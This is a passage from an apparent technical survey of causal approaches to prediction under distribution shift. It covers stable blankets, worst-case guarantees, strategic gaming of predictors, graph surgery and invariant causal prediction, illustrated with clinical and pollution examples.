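This is 1/3 if all the hospitals calibrate alike, and 1/11 if V = 4. Pfister and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of linear models, the weights on all features outside the stable blanket approach zero as the differences between source domains grow.

The pooled predictor beats the stable blanket when c² is below 1.5 + 2V at the target. With V = 4, a typical source hospital is shifted by 2, and pooling is better for target shifts of up to about 3.1. The stable blanket is therefore most useful when the target may differ from the sources by clearly more than the sources differ from each other. Pfister and colleagues likewise expect a benefit when the shifts in the training data are weaker than those at the target.

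Pooling does worse when the slope of a relationship changes than when its constant does. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) analyse a label with some stable features and one shifted child, Z = γ · Y + noise, where each domain draws its own γ at random. They prove that if γ has mean zero, pooled regression has a larger average error on new domains than regression on the stable features alone. The pooled model weights Z to suit the slopes in its source domains, but the slope in a new domain may have the opposite sign. If γ has some other mean, regression on the stable features has the lower average error only when the slopes vary enough.

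### Guarantees for the worst case

These comparisons depend on which shifts are likely, and often nobody knows. An alternative is to specify a family of possible domains and choose the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk, which is the predictor's largest expected error across the family.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that the best predictor from a stable subset S has the lowest worst-case risk over a family of domains, even compared with predictors that use all the features. The family contains every domain in which the label has the same distribution given S as it has at the source, whatever the other features do. Their main version is for linear relationships and squared error. Kühne and colleagues extend it to yes-or-no labels and other measures of error.

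The proof starts with any domain in the family and changes it so that the features outside S keep their own distribution but become independent of S and the label. The changed domain is still in the family. The features outside S now carry no information about the label, so no predictor can beat the one from S there. The predictor from S has the same error as before, since the change did not affect S or the label. Every other predictor therefore has at least as large an error in the changed domain as the predictor from S has in the original.

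However, the theorem doesn't help with choosing S, because each subset has its own family. It applies even to the empty set, whose family contains every domain with the same overall distribution of the label. In the clinic example, the family for {X1} includes hospitals where symptoms have nothing to do with severity. A doctor who is confident that symptoms behave alike everywhere has no reason to guard against such hospitals, and can use {X1, X3}. As Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge, source data also cannot show that the target belongs to the chosen subset's family.

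*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) studies which stable information to keep when the family is fixed. It gives a graphical condition under which keeping all of it is worst-case optimal, and a counterexample where the condition fails.

### When people react to the predictor

Sometimes the shift happens because people know about the predictor. Kühne and colleagues model this as a game. A leader publishes a predictor, and then a follower, who represents the people it is used on, changes some of the features to suit their own aims. The leader wants the predictor's error to be small after the follower has acted.

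Their main example is an insurer that predicts claims from a car's colour and its number of safety features. Both are correlated with claims, but only the safety features affect them. A driver who fits more safety features lowers both the premium and the risk, while one who picks a different colour may lower the premium without changing the risk.

They also describe a real case from American credit scoring, where scores traditionally counted accounts that applicants could use without being liable for the charges. Companies began adding applicants, in name only, to strangers' well-kept accounts, typically for $1,000 to $2,000. A study that Kühne and colleagues cite estimated that one such account moves 28% of subprime borrowers and 35% of near-prime borrowers into a higher credit category, though they are no more likely to repay. In 2007 the score developer FICO announced that it would ignore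 these accounts, but after warnings that this might break fair-lending rules, it reduced their weight instead. According to the same study, leaving them out barely affects overall accuracy but makes predictions worse for people with two or fewer accounts of their own.

In the graph, E now represents the follower's action, with arrows to the features the follower can change. There is no arrow from E to the label, so the follower can change the outcome only by changing its causes. The follower's action may depend on variables that did not previously influence the feature being changed, which adds arrows to the graph. Kühne and colleagues prove that the leader can still find the stable blanket from the original graph, provided the new arrows create no cycles and do not start from the label or from features that step 2 removes.

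A leader who wants to prevent gaming might use only the causal parents as features. Kühne and colleagues prove that, for two kinds of follower, the stable blanket does at least as well as the parents alone.

One kind of follower maximizes the leader's error. In every domain, the stable blanket's error is no larger than the parents', so its largest error across domains is no larger either.

The other kind of follower, such as the insurance customers, wants to raise or lower the average prediction and may face a penalty for changing features. For any stable subset, the average prediction in a domain equals the average outcome there. Each possible action therefore changes the average prediction by the same amount under both predictors, so the follower chooses the same action. The stable blanket is at least as accurate as the other predictor in the resulting domain. Because the averages match,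 customers as a group also cannot lower their average premium under a stable predictor unless they lower their average risk.

The order can reverse when the follower has other aims, as Kühne and colleagues show with a small example. The follower sets a switch to 0 or 1. The label is 1 with probability 1/2 when the switch is at 0, and with probability 1/3 when it is at 1. A second feature is always 0 when the switch is at 0, but equals the label when the switch is at 1. The label's only parent is the switch, and its stable blanket contains both features. Suppose the follower wants the average squared prediction to be small. If the leader uses the parents, the follower chooses 1, since (1/3)² is less than (1/2)², and the leader's squared error is 2/9. If the leader uses the stable blanket, the predictions at 1 would equal the label, so their average square would be 1/3. At 0 it is only 1/4,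 so the follower chooses 0, and the leader's squared error is 1/4. The stable blanket predicts at least as well as the parents in either position, but it leads the follower to choose the position that is worse for the leader.

### Conditions for worst-case optimality

The leader may not know what the follower wants. But the error after the follower acts can't exceed the largest error over all available actions, so a predictor with a low worst-case risk offers some protection against any follower. Kühne and colleagues ask when the stable blanket has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors, including those that use shifted children. The family of domains here depends on what the follower can do, whereas in the theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues it depends on the subset.

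They prove that it does under two conditions:

- No child of the label descends from a shifted child, unless it is itself shifted.
- For every domain that could occur, there is another that differs only in that all the shifted children are pure noise.

In the domain with pure noise, the removed features add no information about the label, so no predictor does better than the one that uses the stable blanket. That predictor has the same error there as in the original domain. The clinic example meets both conditions if a target hospital's machine might report random numbers.

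If the machine can only be off by a limited amount, the condition about noise fails, and so does the conclusion. Suppose c lies between −2 and 2. When V = 4, pooled regression learns a weight of 1/11 for X2 − W and weights of 5/11 each for X1 and X3. A predictor with these weights has a squared error of at most 5/11, or about 0.45, compared with 0.5 for the stable blanket. If the limit is 5 instead of 2, the best weights reduce the worst-case error only to 0.49, so the advantage is small if large shifts are possible.

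The condition on the graph matters too. Return to the clinic where doctors treat patients according to the lab reading, and suppose that each unit of X2 lowers the symptom score by t. Then

X3 = Y − t · X2 + noise

The stable blanket is {X1}, and predicting from it gives a squared error of 1. But X3 + t · X2 is what the symptom score would have been without treatment, and it equals severity plus noise at every hospital. Averaging it with X1 gives an error of 1/2, whatever happens to the machine. This predictor uses the shifted lab reading only to undo the effect of the treatment.

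Kühne and colleagues give an even simpler example. The label is the result of a fair coin toss, and a test reports that result. The test is always right when a switch is off, and wrong with some probability p below one half when it is on. The follower controls the switch, possibly after seeing the coin. The stable blanket excludes both features, because the switch is a shifted child and the test result descends from it. That leaves no features and a squared error of 1/4. A predictor that uses both the switch and the test can achieve an error of p(1 − p) or less, which is 0.09 for p = 0.1. For squared error, Kühne and colleagues prove that every graph that violates the first condition has some model in which the stable blanket is not worst-case optimal. They also note that for any graph there are models in which it is optimal, so the graph alone cannot determine whether the stable blanket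 is optimal.

Combining features to cancel a shift can also fail. In another of their examples, the label has variance 1 and two readings share the same offset, but only one of them depends on the label. Subtracting one reading from the other removes the offset, and the best predictor from the difference has a squared error of 2/3 in every training domain. The stable blanket is empty here, so predicting from it gives an error of 1. But the readings need not share an offset in other domains. If the follower replaces the informative reading with noise and leaves the other alone, the error of the predictor that uses the difference rises to at least 11/9, while the stable blanket's error stays at 1.

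## Hidden causes, and what remains when no useful subset is stable

So far the causal parents have been a safe but wasteful choice of features. They form a stable subset if E has no arrow into the label and no unmeasured variable affects both the label and one of its causes. If such a variable exists, even a predictor that uses only true causes of the label can fail when the distribution shifts.

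### A true cause that misleads

Suppose a hidden variable H, such as poverty, both exposes people to the pollutant and makes the disease worse:

- X1 = H + c
- Y = X1 + H + noise

H and the noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Everyone's exposure is higher by c in the target district, and c = 0 at the source.

At the source, X1 equals H, so Y = 2·X1 + noise. A regression fits the rule 2·X1, with a squared error of 1. Half of that slope is the effect of exposure, and the other half comes from H, which X1 stands in for. At the target, H = X1 − c, so the best prediction is 2·X1 − c, and the source rule has a squared error of 1 + c².

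In the graph, two paths connect E to the label Y: E → X1 → Y and E → X1 ↔ Y. Conditioning on X1 blocks the first path but opens the second, where X1 is a collider. Leaving X1 out blocks the second path but leaves the first open. The only subsets are {X1} and the empty set, so no subset is stable.

A doctor who knew the true effect of exposure could predict severity as X1 instead of 2·X1. The error would then be H + noise, which has variance 2 in every district. But the doctor could not learn this rule from the source data, because the data would look exactly the same if H had no effect on severity and exposure had twice the effect. In that case, 2·X1 would be right everywhere. Telling the two cases apart requires further evidence, such as an experiment or a second source hospital with a different c.

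A hidden variable can also lie between a feature and the label. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) discusses a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. The model was meant to help decide whom to admit, so it would have rated these patients as low-risk before they received the care that protected them. Conditioning on intensive care would block the effect of the admission policy, but, as with exposure in the polluted district, this is possible only if the records include it.

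### Blankets when some causes are hidden

Xiang (2026), in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, derives the Markov blanket and the stable blanket for such graphs. The main new concept is a variable's district, which contains the variable and every other variable connected to it by a path of only two-headed arrows. In the pollution example, X1 belongs to the label's district.

The Markov blanket now consists of the label's district, its children's districts, and the parents of every variable in those districts, excluding the label itself. It grows because each variable inside a chain of two-headed arrows is a collider, so conditioning on it opens the path to the next variable, which then also carries information about the label. A feature can therefore belong to the blanket without being a cause, an effect or a coparent of the label. For example, if poverty also affects diet,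 diet helps predict severity even if it has no influence on the disease.

When some causes are hidden, the absence of an arrow from E into the label does not guarantee a stable subset. Xiang assumes that E has no arrow into any variable in the label's district, which the pollution example violates. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if exposure had no effect on severity and were correlated with it only through poverty, the empty set would be stable, though useless.

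Even when the condition holds, there may be no single best stable subset. Recall the clinic where nobody records storage time and the shifted calibration is that of a second substance, K. The relevant path is E → K ↔ X2 ← Y, so a stable subset must leave out K or X2:

- Leaving out K gives {X1, X2, X3}, with a squared error of 0.4.
- Leaving out X2 gives {X1, X3}, with an error of 0.5, because K is useless without X2.

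For each chain of this kind, a stable subset must leave out at least one suitable collider and all its descendants. Xiang calls the smallest set that keeps the remaining information a stable frontier, and calls it a stable blanket only if every choice of colliders leads to the same frontier. Leaving out the colliders farthest from the label tends to keep more features, and in the clinic it gives the better subset. But in one of Xiang's examples, two choices lead to frontiers of five and four features, and neither contains the other. The graph does not show which predicts better, so choosing between them requires comparing them on source data.

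### Feedback loops

Some causal relationships run in both directions, as when price affects supply and supply affects price. Xiang handles these by grouping variables that all affect one another, directly or indirectly, and changing the separation rule. Under the new rule, knowing the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks a path only if the path follows an arrow from that variable to a variable outside its group.

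When a causal graph has loops, a variable far from the label can belong to the Markov blanket because it shares a loop with the label or with one of the label's children. Loops can also increase the number of features that a shift excludes. If E has an arrow into one member of a child's loop, the stable blanket excludes the whole loop and everything downstream of it. In Xiang's example with ten features, the Markov blanket contains eight and the stable blanket contains three.

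If the graph has loops but no hidden variables, the stable blanket is unique, provided that the equations have a unique solution and E has no arrow into the label's loop. The second condition is strict. Suppose doctors raise the dose of a drug when the disease gets worse, and the drug eases the disease. Dose and severity then form a loop, and a difference in dosing policy between two hospitals violates the condition because it gives E an arrow into that loop. If the graph has both loops and hidden causes, E must also have no arrow into any loop connected to the label's loop through a chain of two-headed arrows.

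### Conditioning, intervening and counterfactuals

Dropping a feature can discard stable information along with the unstable. In their 2022 paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues arrange the ways of removing a shifted relationship into three levels: conditioning on a subset, imagining an intervention, and computing a counterfactual. Their example graph has features V, X and Z and the arrows V → Y, Y → X, Y ↔ X, X → Z and Y → Z. Only the arrow Y → X is unstable. Here are equations that fit it:

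- Y = V + H + noise
- X = b·Y + H + noise
- Z = X + Y + noise

V, the hidden H and the noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The slope b is 1 at the source and may be anything at the target. Bayes' rule gives

P(y | v, x, z) ∝ P(y | v) · P(x | y, v) · P(z | x, y)

and only the middle factor depends on b.

Conditioning on a stable subset means using V alone, because including X or Z opens the path from E to the label. This discards the middle factor, but also P(z | x, y), which is the same in every domain. The squared error is 2.

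**Intervening** means asking what we would predict if someone had set X to its observed value by hand, written do(X). As with the sprinkler, this deletes every arrow into X. The middle factor disappears and the other two stay:

P(y | v, z, do(x)) ∝ P(y | v) · P(z | x, y)

Here the prediction is (V + 2(Z − X))/3, and its error is 2/3 whatever b is. The predictor still uses X, but only to work out how much of Z is due to the label. The intervention also deletes the two-headed arrow between Y and X, even though that relationship is stable.

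A counterfactual can delete only the unstable arrow. It is the value X would have had for the same patient if Y had been 0. This value is X − b·Y, which equals H + noise. It keeps the information X carries about H, and the error falls to 0.6.

| Information used | Arrows removed at X | b = 1 (source) | b = 0 | b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V, X, Z as learned at the source | none | 0.33 | 0.89 | 2.11 |
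| V alone | all, along with Z's arrows | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| V and Z, with do(X) | Y → X and Y ↔ X | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| V, Z and the counterfactual X | Y → X | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The predictor in the last row can't be used in practice, because calculating X − b·Y requires the label we want to predict and the slope at the target, which we don't know. No other predictor can guarantee an error of 0.6 either. If b = −1/2, the effect of Y on X exactly offsets the correlation through H, so X adds no information about Y once V is known. Even a model fitted to labelled target data would then have an error of 2/3. Counterfactuals are easier to use when they remove the effect of a measured feature, as subtracting X from Z does.

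The three levels also differ in what we must know to use them. Source data are always enough to learn a conditional distribution. An interventional distribution may not be identifiable, meaning that two models with the same graph can give the same distribution for the source data but different distributions under the intervention, as in the pollution example. Counterfactuals generally also require assumptions about the form of the equations, some of which even an experiment can't test.

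Subbaswamy and colleagues show that any stable conditional distribution can be rewritten as a stable interventional one, and any stable interventional distribution as a counterfactual one. A stable interventional or counterfactual distribution may therefore exist even when no stable subset can be found. An existing algorithm finds a stable interventional distribution whenever there is an identifiable one, but they left the equivalent for counterfactuals as an open problem.

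### Graph surgery

That algorithm is the graph surgery estimator, which Subbaswamy and colleagues introduced in their 2019 paper on dataset shift. Their main example is diagnosing lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, which aspirin relieves. Smoking, which nobody recorded, causes cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Prescribing policy differs between hospitals, so the graph has an arrow from E to aspirin.

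The only stable subset is empty. Conditioning on aspirin opens the path from E through smoking to cancer, and so does conditioning on chest pain, which is an effect of aspirin. Graph surgery instead predicts from

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) · P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

Suppose 10% of patients have cancer. Among patients not taking aspirin, 80% of those with cancer and 20% of those without it have chest pain. Among patients taking aspirin, the figures are 60% and 5%. For a patient with chest pain, the formula gives a cancer probability of 31% without aspirin and 57% with it. Pain is therefore stronger evidence of cancer in a patient taking aspirin, whatever the prescribing policy. The formula leaves out the other reason aspirin matters, which is that people who take it are more likely to smoke.

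The general procedure is:

1. Replace hidden variables with two-headed arrows, and list the features that have an arrow from E.
2. For each subset of the remaining features, write down the distribution of the label given that subset, under an intervention on all the shifted features.
3. Use a known procedure, the ID algorithm, to check whether the source distribution determines the result, and if so by what formula.
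4. Fit each formula that passes, and keep the one with the lowest error on source data held back from training.

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that every estimator this procedure returns is stable, and that if the procedure fails, no stable estimator of this type exists. The procedure also succeeds whenever a stable subset exists. In the clinic where doctors treat patients according to the lab reading, for example, surgery yields the correction X3 + t·X2, which has half the error of the stable blanket.

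Surgery fails for the pollution example as it stands, but an extra measurement can rescue it. Suppose exposure affects severity only through a biomarker M:

- M = X1 + noise
- Y = M + H + noise

There is still no stable subset, not even the empty one. But a source regression on both features now gives M + X1, which separates the biomarker's effect from the contribution of H. The surgery formula averages over the source distribution of X1:

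P(y | m, do(x1)) = Σ P(y | x, m) · P(x), summed over all values x of exposure

For continuous exposure, the sum becomes an integral. Since X1 averages 0 at the source, the prediction is M. Its error is 2 in every district, while the regression's error is 1 + c². Researchers call this the front-door graph.

If E has an arrow into the label, surgery can also intervene on the label. It then deletes the arrows into the label and predicts from the label's effects alone, as if every label value had been equally likely beforehand. This also helps in the original pollution example if the clinic records the symptom score, X3 = Y + noise. The predictor is then X3, and its error is 1 for every c.

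Treating all label values as equally likely can badly distort probabilities, though. In the lung cancer example, it would raise the estimated cancer probabilities for patients with pain from 31% to 80% and from 57% to 92%. Even without an intervention on the label, stability is a weaker guarantee here than for a stable subset. Surgery uses the same formula at every hospital, but its 57% estimate need not match the actual share of such patients with cancer at any hospital. At a hospital that gives aspirin mainly to smokers, the true share is higher.

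Surgery also requires a correct graph, including its two-headed arrows. Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, note that such methods can capture more stable information than subsets can, but that they require the full graph to be known.

### Interventions and the worst case

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, when the full interventional distribution is identifiable, the surgery predictor has the lowest worst-case risk in two cases. In the first, it reduces to an ordinary prediction from a stable subset. In the second, its formula does not use the shifted features, as in the biomarker example. In other cases, another predictor may have a lower worst-case risk.

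The 2022 paper by Subbaswamy and colleagues explains why an interventional predictor may not minimize worst-case risk. Such a predictor is the best one for an imaginary domain in which the shifted feature is uniformly random. Minimizing worst-case risk requires training for the hardest domain, the one whose best predictor has the largest error, and this is generally a different domain.

In their counterexample, the label Y is a fair coin toss, and two features are each 0 or 1. Feature A depends on Y in a way that may change arbitrarily. Feature B is always 1 if A differs from Y, and is 1 half the time if A matches Y. The only stable subset is empty, and predicting from it gives a squared error of 0.25.

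If B is 0, A must match the toss, so the predictors differ only when B is 1. Let a be the probability that A matches the toss in a given domain. The interventional predictor assumes a = 1/2, so when B is 1 it puts the probability of a match at 1/3. Its error is (1 + a)/9, which rises to 0.22 if A always matches.

In the hardest domain, a is 2 − √2 (about 0.59). The best predictor for that domain gives a probability of 0.41 that A matches when B is 1, and its error is 0.17 in every domain. The interventional predictor is therefore not worst-case optimal, though it has lower error than this predictor whenever a is below about 0.54.

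Which domain is hardest depends on how we measure error, and with many features nobody can find it by hand. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest an algorithm that alternates between reweighting the source data to imitate the shift that hurts the current predictor most and improving the predictor on the reweighted data. They count the result as a counterfactual method because it replaces the shifted mechanism instead of deleting it. They later compare all three levels on sepsis prediction.

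### Bounding the error when the data cannot determine it

Sometimes the graph and the source data do not determine a predictor's error in the target domain, but still limit how large it can be. Jalaldoust and colleagues call finding such a limit partial transportability. The tightest limit is the predictor's largest target error under any set of models that fits the assumed graph and reproduces the source data. More source data cannot remove this uncertainty, because it comes from mechanisms that the source domains do not determine.

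In one example, the label depends on ten binary causes and a hidden variable that flips it 20% of the time. Feature W is a noisy reading of the hidden variable. Feature Z copies the label 90% of the time and W otherwise. The mechanisms that generate the ten causes and W shift, and in the target domain W is no better than a coin toss.

| Features used | First source | Second source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
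| Ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The ten causes are a stable subset. {Z} fails the separation test, but predicting from it is far more accurate. Since the mechanism of Z does not shift, Z copies the label at least 90% of the time in every domain, so the error is at most 10%. A search restricted to stable subsets would miss this predictor.

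Other bounds are too loose to be useful. A second example has one binary feature X, with X → Y and X ↔ Y. The target shares the label's mechanism with one of two sources and the feature's mechanism with the other. A classifier that predicts the opposite of X is wrong at most about a tenth of the time in each source.

To bound the classifier's target error, Jalaldoust and colleagues sort cases by how the label would respond to X: always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite. Combined with the two values of X, this gives eight groups. We can learn from one source how common each value of X will be at the target, and the other source limits how common each response can be. But we can't learn from either how often each response will occur with each value of X. With the example's numbers, a classifier that does well in both sources could therefore have a target error as high as 96%, even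 though the actual mechanisms would produce an error just under 10%.

The number of groups grows very quickly with the number of variables, so for larger problems Jalaldoust and colleagues represent the mechanisms with neural networks. These networks share parameters wherever two domains share a mechanism according to the graph. They then search for the models under which a given predictor has the largest error. Another algorithm, Causal Robust Optimization, uses this search to look for the predictor with the lowest worst-case error.

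### When the label's own mechanism shifts

If E has an arrow into the label, no subset is stable, and surgery has to ignore how common each label value is. Unlabelled data from the target can supply that information. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) shows how to use this data when at least one child of the label has not shifted.

Take a yes-or-no disease label, some features S that are not effects of the disease, and a test score C that is. Suppose the disease's mechanism differs between hospitals but the test's does not, and that S includes any other parents of the test score. Let p(s) be the probability of disease at the target for people with features s. The average test score of these people is a mixture of two averages:

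m(s) = p(s) · m₁(s) + (1 − p(s)) · m₀(s)

where m₁(s) is the average among those with the disease and m₀(s) the average among those without it. If these two averages differ, we can solve for p(s):

p(s) = (m(s) − m₀(s)) / (m₁(s) − m₀(s))

Labelled source data give m₁ and m₀, which are the same at both hospitals, and the target's unlabelled records give m. For example, suppose the score at one exposure level averages 20 in ill people and 10 in healthy people. If people with that exposure average 13 at the target hospital, 30% of them have the disease.

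Goddard and Xiang call this environment-label separation, because it splits the prediction into a part that doesn't vary with the environment and a part that can be estimated without labels. It still works when a hidden variable causes both the label and a feature in S, as long as that variable doesn't also affect the test.

The same idea also works for the pollution example, where the label is continuous. Since the symptom score X3 equals Y plus noise, regressing it on exposure X1 in the target's unlabelled records gives 2·X1 − c, the correct rule for the target. This rule has an error of 1, and averaging its prediction with each patient's own symptom score reduces the error to 1/2.

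The method depends heavily on the child being unshifted, which we cannot confirm from unlabelled data. If the target's machine read 2 points too high, the average score would be 15 instead of 13, and we would estimate that 50% of these people were ill. Estimation errors also matter more when the test separates the groups poorly. An error of 1 point in the target average changes the estimated probability by 10 percentage points if the average scores of ill and healthy people differ by 10 points, and by 50 percentage points if they differ by 2.

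For a label with L values, the basic method needs L − 1 unshifted children whose averages respond to the label in different enough ways for the equations to have a unique solution. If there are fewer, Goddard and Xiang suggest assuming a particular form for the label's probabilities, such as a logistic model, and choosing the parameters that best match the target's averages. They describe this as a heuristic because many sets of probabilities may fit those averages equally well.

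## Procedures for finding stable subsets when the graph is unknown

The graph is often uncertain, but labelled data from several sources can partly make up for this. If a subset's relationship to the label differs between sources, the subset is not stable. Subsets that pass this test may still fail in the target, because the target may differ from the sources in ways that the sources do not differ from one another.

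### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced a procedure for finding the label's causal parents. It needs labelled data from at least two sources, but nobody has to know which mechanisms differ between them. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each subset of features, test whether the regression of the label on that subset is the same in every source, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
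2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Output the features that appear in every remaining subset.

The faster of the two tests fits one regression to the pooled data, then checks whether the residuals (labels minus predictions) have the same mean and variance in each source. Suppose the clinic has data from three hospitals of equal size, whose calibrations c are −2, 0 and 2. Pooled regression on the lab reading alone predicts severity as 0.3·X2, and the residuals average 0.6, 0 and −0.6 at the three hospitals, so {X2} fails with enough patients. The residuals from {X1, X3} average 0 at all three, so that subset passes.

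Instead of requiring a graph, the procedure assumes that some subset of features has the same relationship to the label in every source. The label's parents form such a subset unless the label's own mechanism varies between sources or a hidden variable affects both the label and a parent. The procedure guarantees, with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%, that its output contains only parents.

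If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, the set of parents passes with probability at least 95%. The output contains only features that are in every passing subset, so whenever the set of parents passes, the output contains only parents. Ten features require 1,024 tests, but the procedure needs no correction for multiple testing because this guarantee depends only on the test of the parents. It also doesn't require faithfulness, because if effects happen to cancel and an extra subset passes, that can remove features from the output but can't add any.

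Because of this caution, the output is often empty. With a single source there is nothing to compare, so every subset passes, including the empty set. In the clinic example with three hospitals, the eight subsets without X2 pass. One of them is the empty set, so the output is empty however many patients the hospitals have. If exposure also varied between the hospitals, {X1} and some larger subsets would pass, all containing X1, and the output would correctly be {X1}.

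Peters and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the output includes all the parents if each feature shifts on its own in at least one source. For some graphs a single shift is enough. Suppose income affects exposure, both affect severity, and the hospitals differ only in the mechanism for exposure. A stable subset must include exposure to block E → exposure → severity. But exposure is a collider on E → exposure ← income → severity, so including it opens that path, and the subset must also include income to block it. Every subset that passes therefore contains both parents, and so does the output. If the hospitals differed only in income, {income} would pass by itself, and the output would leave out exposure.

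An output that contains only parents may still be a poor set of features, or even an unstable one. Suppose the clinic also records how far each patient lives from the pollution source, and the hospitals differ only in that distance, so the path is E → distance → X1 → Y. Both {distance} and {X1} pass the separation test, but they share no features, so the output is empty. The empty set fails the test because average severity differs between the hospitals. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also point out that if all the sources are identical, this procedure uses no features, although the best choice for prediction would be to use all of them.

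Peters and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if people split one dataset into sources instead of using separate hospitals, provided the label does not affect the variable they split by. They could split by the year of a visit, for example. Splitting patients by ward would not be safe if doctors assign wards according to severity.

Hidden common causes require a different test. In the pollution example, X1 = H + c and Y = X1 + H + noise, where H is hidden. If the source hospitals have different values of c, both {X1} and the empty set fail the usual test. Peters and colleagues propose looking for a coefficient γ that gives Y − γ·X1 the same distribution in every source. The mean of Y − γ·X1 is (1 − γ)·c, so only γ = 1 works, which is the true effect of exposure. The 95% guarantee still holds if the hidden variables have the same distribution in every source. However, regression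 within each hospital gives a slope of 2, so it cannot find γ. Searching for γ with many features is a much harder computation.

### Choosing the most accurate subset that passes

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues use similar tests for prediction. Their algorithm also needs labelled data from several sources, and none from the target. It regresses the label on each subset of features using the pooled data, then tests whether the residuals on held-out data have the same distribution in every source. It keeps the passing subset with the smallest held-out error, rather than intersecting all those that pass. With the three hospitals, this should be {X1, X3} or {X1, W, X3}, which make the same predictions with unlimited data.

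Without the graph, these procedures assume that some subset of features has the same relationship to the label in all the sources, and that this relationship also holds in the target. Only the first assumption can be tested on the source data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that nothing useful can be said about an unseen domain without an assumption like the second. Their result on worst-case risk applies if the second assumption is true of the chosen subset, but otherwise nothing limits the error.

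A subset that is stable across the sources can easily be unstable in the target, because the search can exclude a feature only if its relationship to the label varies between the sources. If all three source hospitals calibrate their machines alike, all 16 subsets pass the stability test, and the search picks the most accurate one, which is the Markov blanket. The error of a predictor that uses this subset then grows without limit as the target hospital's calibration moves away from that of the sources.

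With few patients, the tests miss real differences, so more subsets pass. Invariant causal prediction then returns fewer features, but its output is no less trustworthy. The subset search becomes less trustworthy because an unstable subset that passes by mistake may well have the smallest error and be selected. The user can make the test stricter by raising the p-value that a subset must exceed. At a threshold of zero, every subset passes and the search is ordinary feature selection. Near one, no subset passes, and the user can only predict the average label.

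The choice of test also matters. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues offer two:

- The Levene test, for normally distributed data, checks whether the residuals have equal variance in every source. They argue that an intercept in the regression makes the residual means zero. But a single intercept only makes the overall mean zero. At the three hospitals, the residuals from {X2} have different means but the same variance, so this test would miss the shift.
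- A kernel test checks whether the residuals depend on the source in any way. It would detect the shift, given enough data.

An exhaustive search took an average of 0.067 seconds with 6 features and 1.57 seconds with 10. At the same speed per subset, 30 features would take about 19 days. For larger problems, the search can first discard irrelevant features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. This is harmless if the lasso keeps the whole Markov blanket. A greedy version, which adds or removes one feature at a time, took 1.21 seconds with 30 features, but it is not guaranteed to find the best subset, or any stable one.

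Several subsets usually pass the test, and a cautious user might not want to rely on only one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest reporting the predictions of all the subsets that pass. If one of the tested subsets is stable in the target, the list includes its prediction with a probability set by the test.

With a few labelled cases from the target, one can test the second assumption and also use the features outside the stable subset. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues treat those features as missing in the source data and estimate all the relationships together, assuming normal distributions. They give no guarantee for this method. In the clinic example, it would learn the relationship between severity and {X1, X3} from the source hospitals, and how to interpret the clinic's own machine from the labelled target patients.

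### Proving stability with a theorem prover

Magliacane and colleagues do not assume that invariance across the sources extends to the target. Their method uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data to look for a subset of features that d-separates E from the label in every graph consistent with the data and their assumptions. It therefore does not need to identify a single graph.

These procedures assume faithfulness and the conditions on E described earlier, namely that E has no arrow into the label, no measured cause, and no hidden cause in common with a measured variable. They also assume that any independence involving the label that holds in the source also holds in the target. This is reasonable for experiments that switch off one gene, which should not create new causal relationships among the others. The target may have extra independences, as it would if someone fixed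 a variable by hand.

The method works as follows:

1. Rank the feature subsets by their prediction error in the source.
2. Test which variables are independent of which others, given various sets of known variables. Tests that involve the label use only source data, while the rest also use the target data.
3. Give the results and the assumptions to an automatic theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical rules.
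4. Starting with the most accurate subset, ask whether it must separate E from the label. Use the first subset for which the answer is yes.

The prover may show that a subset is stable, show that it is not, or reach no conclusion. If it cannot show that any subset is stable, the method makes no prediction. Test results from limited data can contradict one another, so in practice the program weighs them and reports a confidence level for each answer. If all the test results are correct, its proofs are correct. With suitable tests, the chance of misjudging a subset approaches zero as the sample grows.

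Magliacane and colleagues' method could handle about seven variables on a laptop. When Javidian and colleagues tried it on 12 variables, it ran for 72 hours and crashed without a result.

### Three test results that prove a subset stable

An example from Magliacane and colleagues shows how such a proof works. There are two features, X1 and X3, which are not the clinic's, and the label Y. Apart from E, which separates source from target, there is a second context variable C, such as the dose of a drug, that varies within the source. Nothing measured causes C, and no hidden variable affects both C and a feature or the label. Three results come from the source data:

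- C and Y are dependent.
- C and Y are independent given X1.
- C and X3 are independent given Y.

The first two results determine how C, X1 and Y are connected. C and X1 must be dependent, since otherwise X1 could not account for the dependence between C and Y. No measured variable causes C, so C must affect X1. If Y affected X1, or a hidden variable affected both X1 and Y, then X1 would be a collider between C and Y, and conditioning on X1 would make C and Y dependent, which the second result rules out. This leaves only C → X1 → Y, perhaps with X3 along the way.

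The third result shows where X3 can be. Consider each possible connection:

- If X3 affected Y, or shared a hidden cause with it, Y would be a collider between X1 and X3. Conditioning on Y would make C and X3 dependent.
- If X3 affected X1, or shared a hidden cause with it, X1 would be a collider. Y is a descendant of X1, so conditioning on Y would again make C and X3 dependent.
- If C or X1 affected X3 directly, C and X3 would be dependent even given Y.

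Each of these contradicts the third result. Among C, X1 and Y, only Y can have an arrow to X3.

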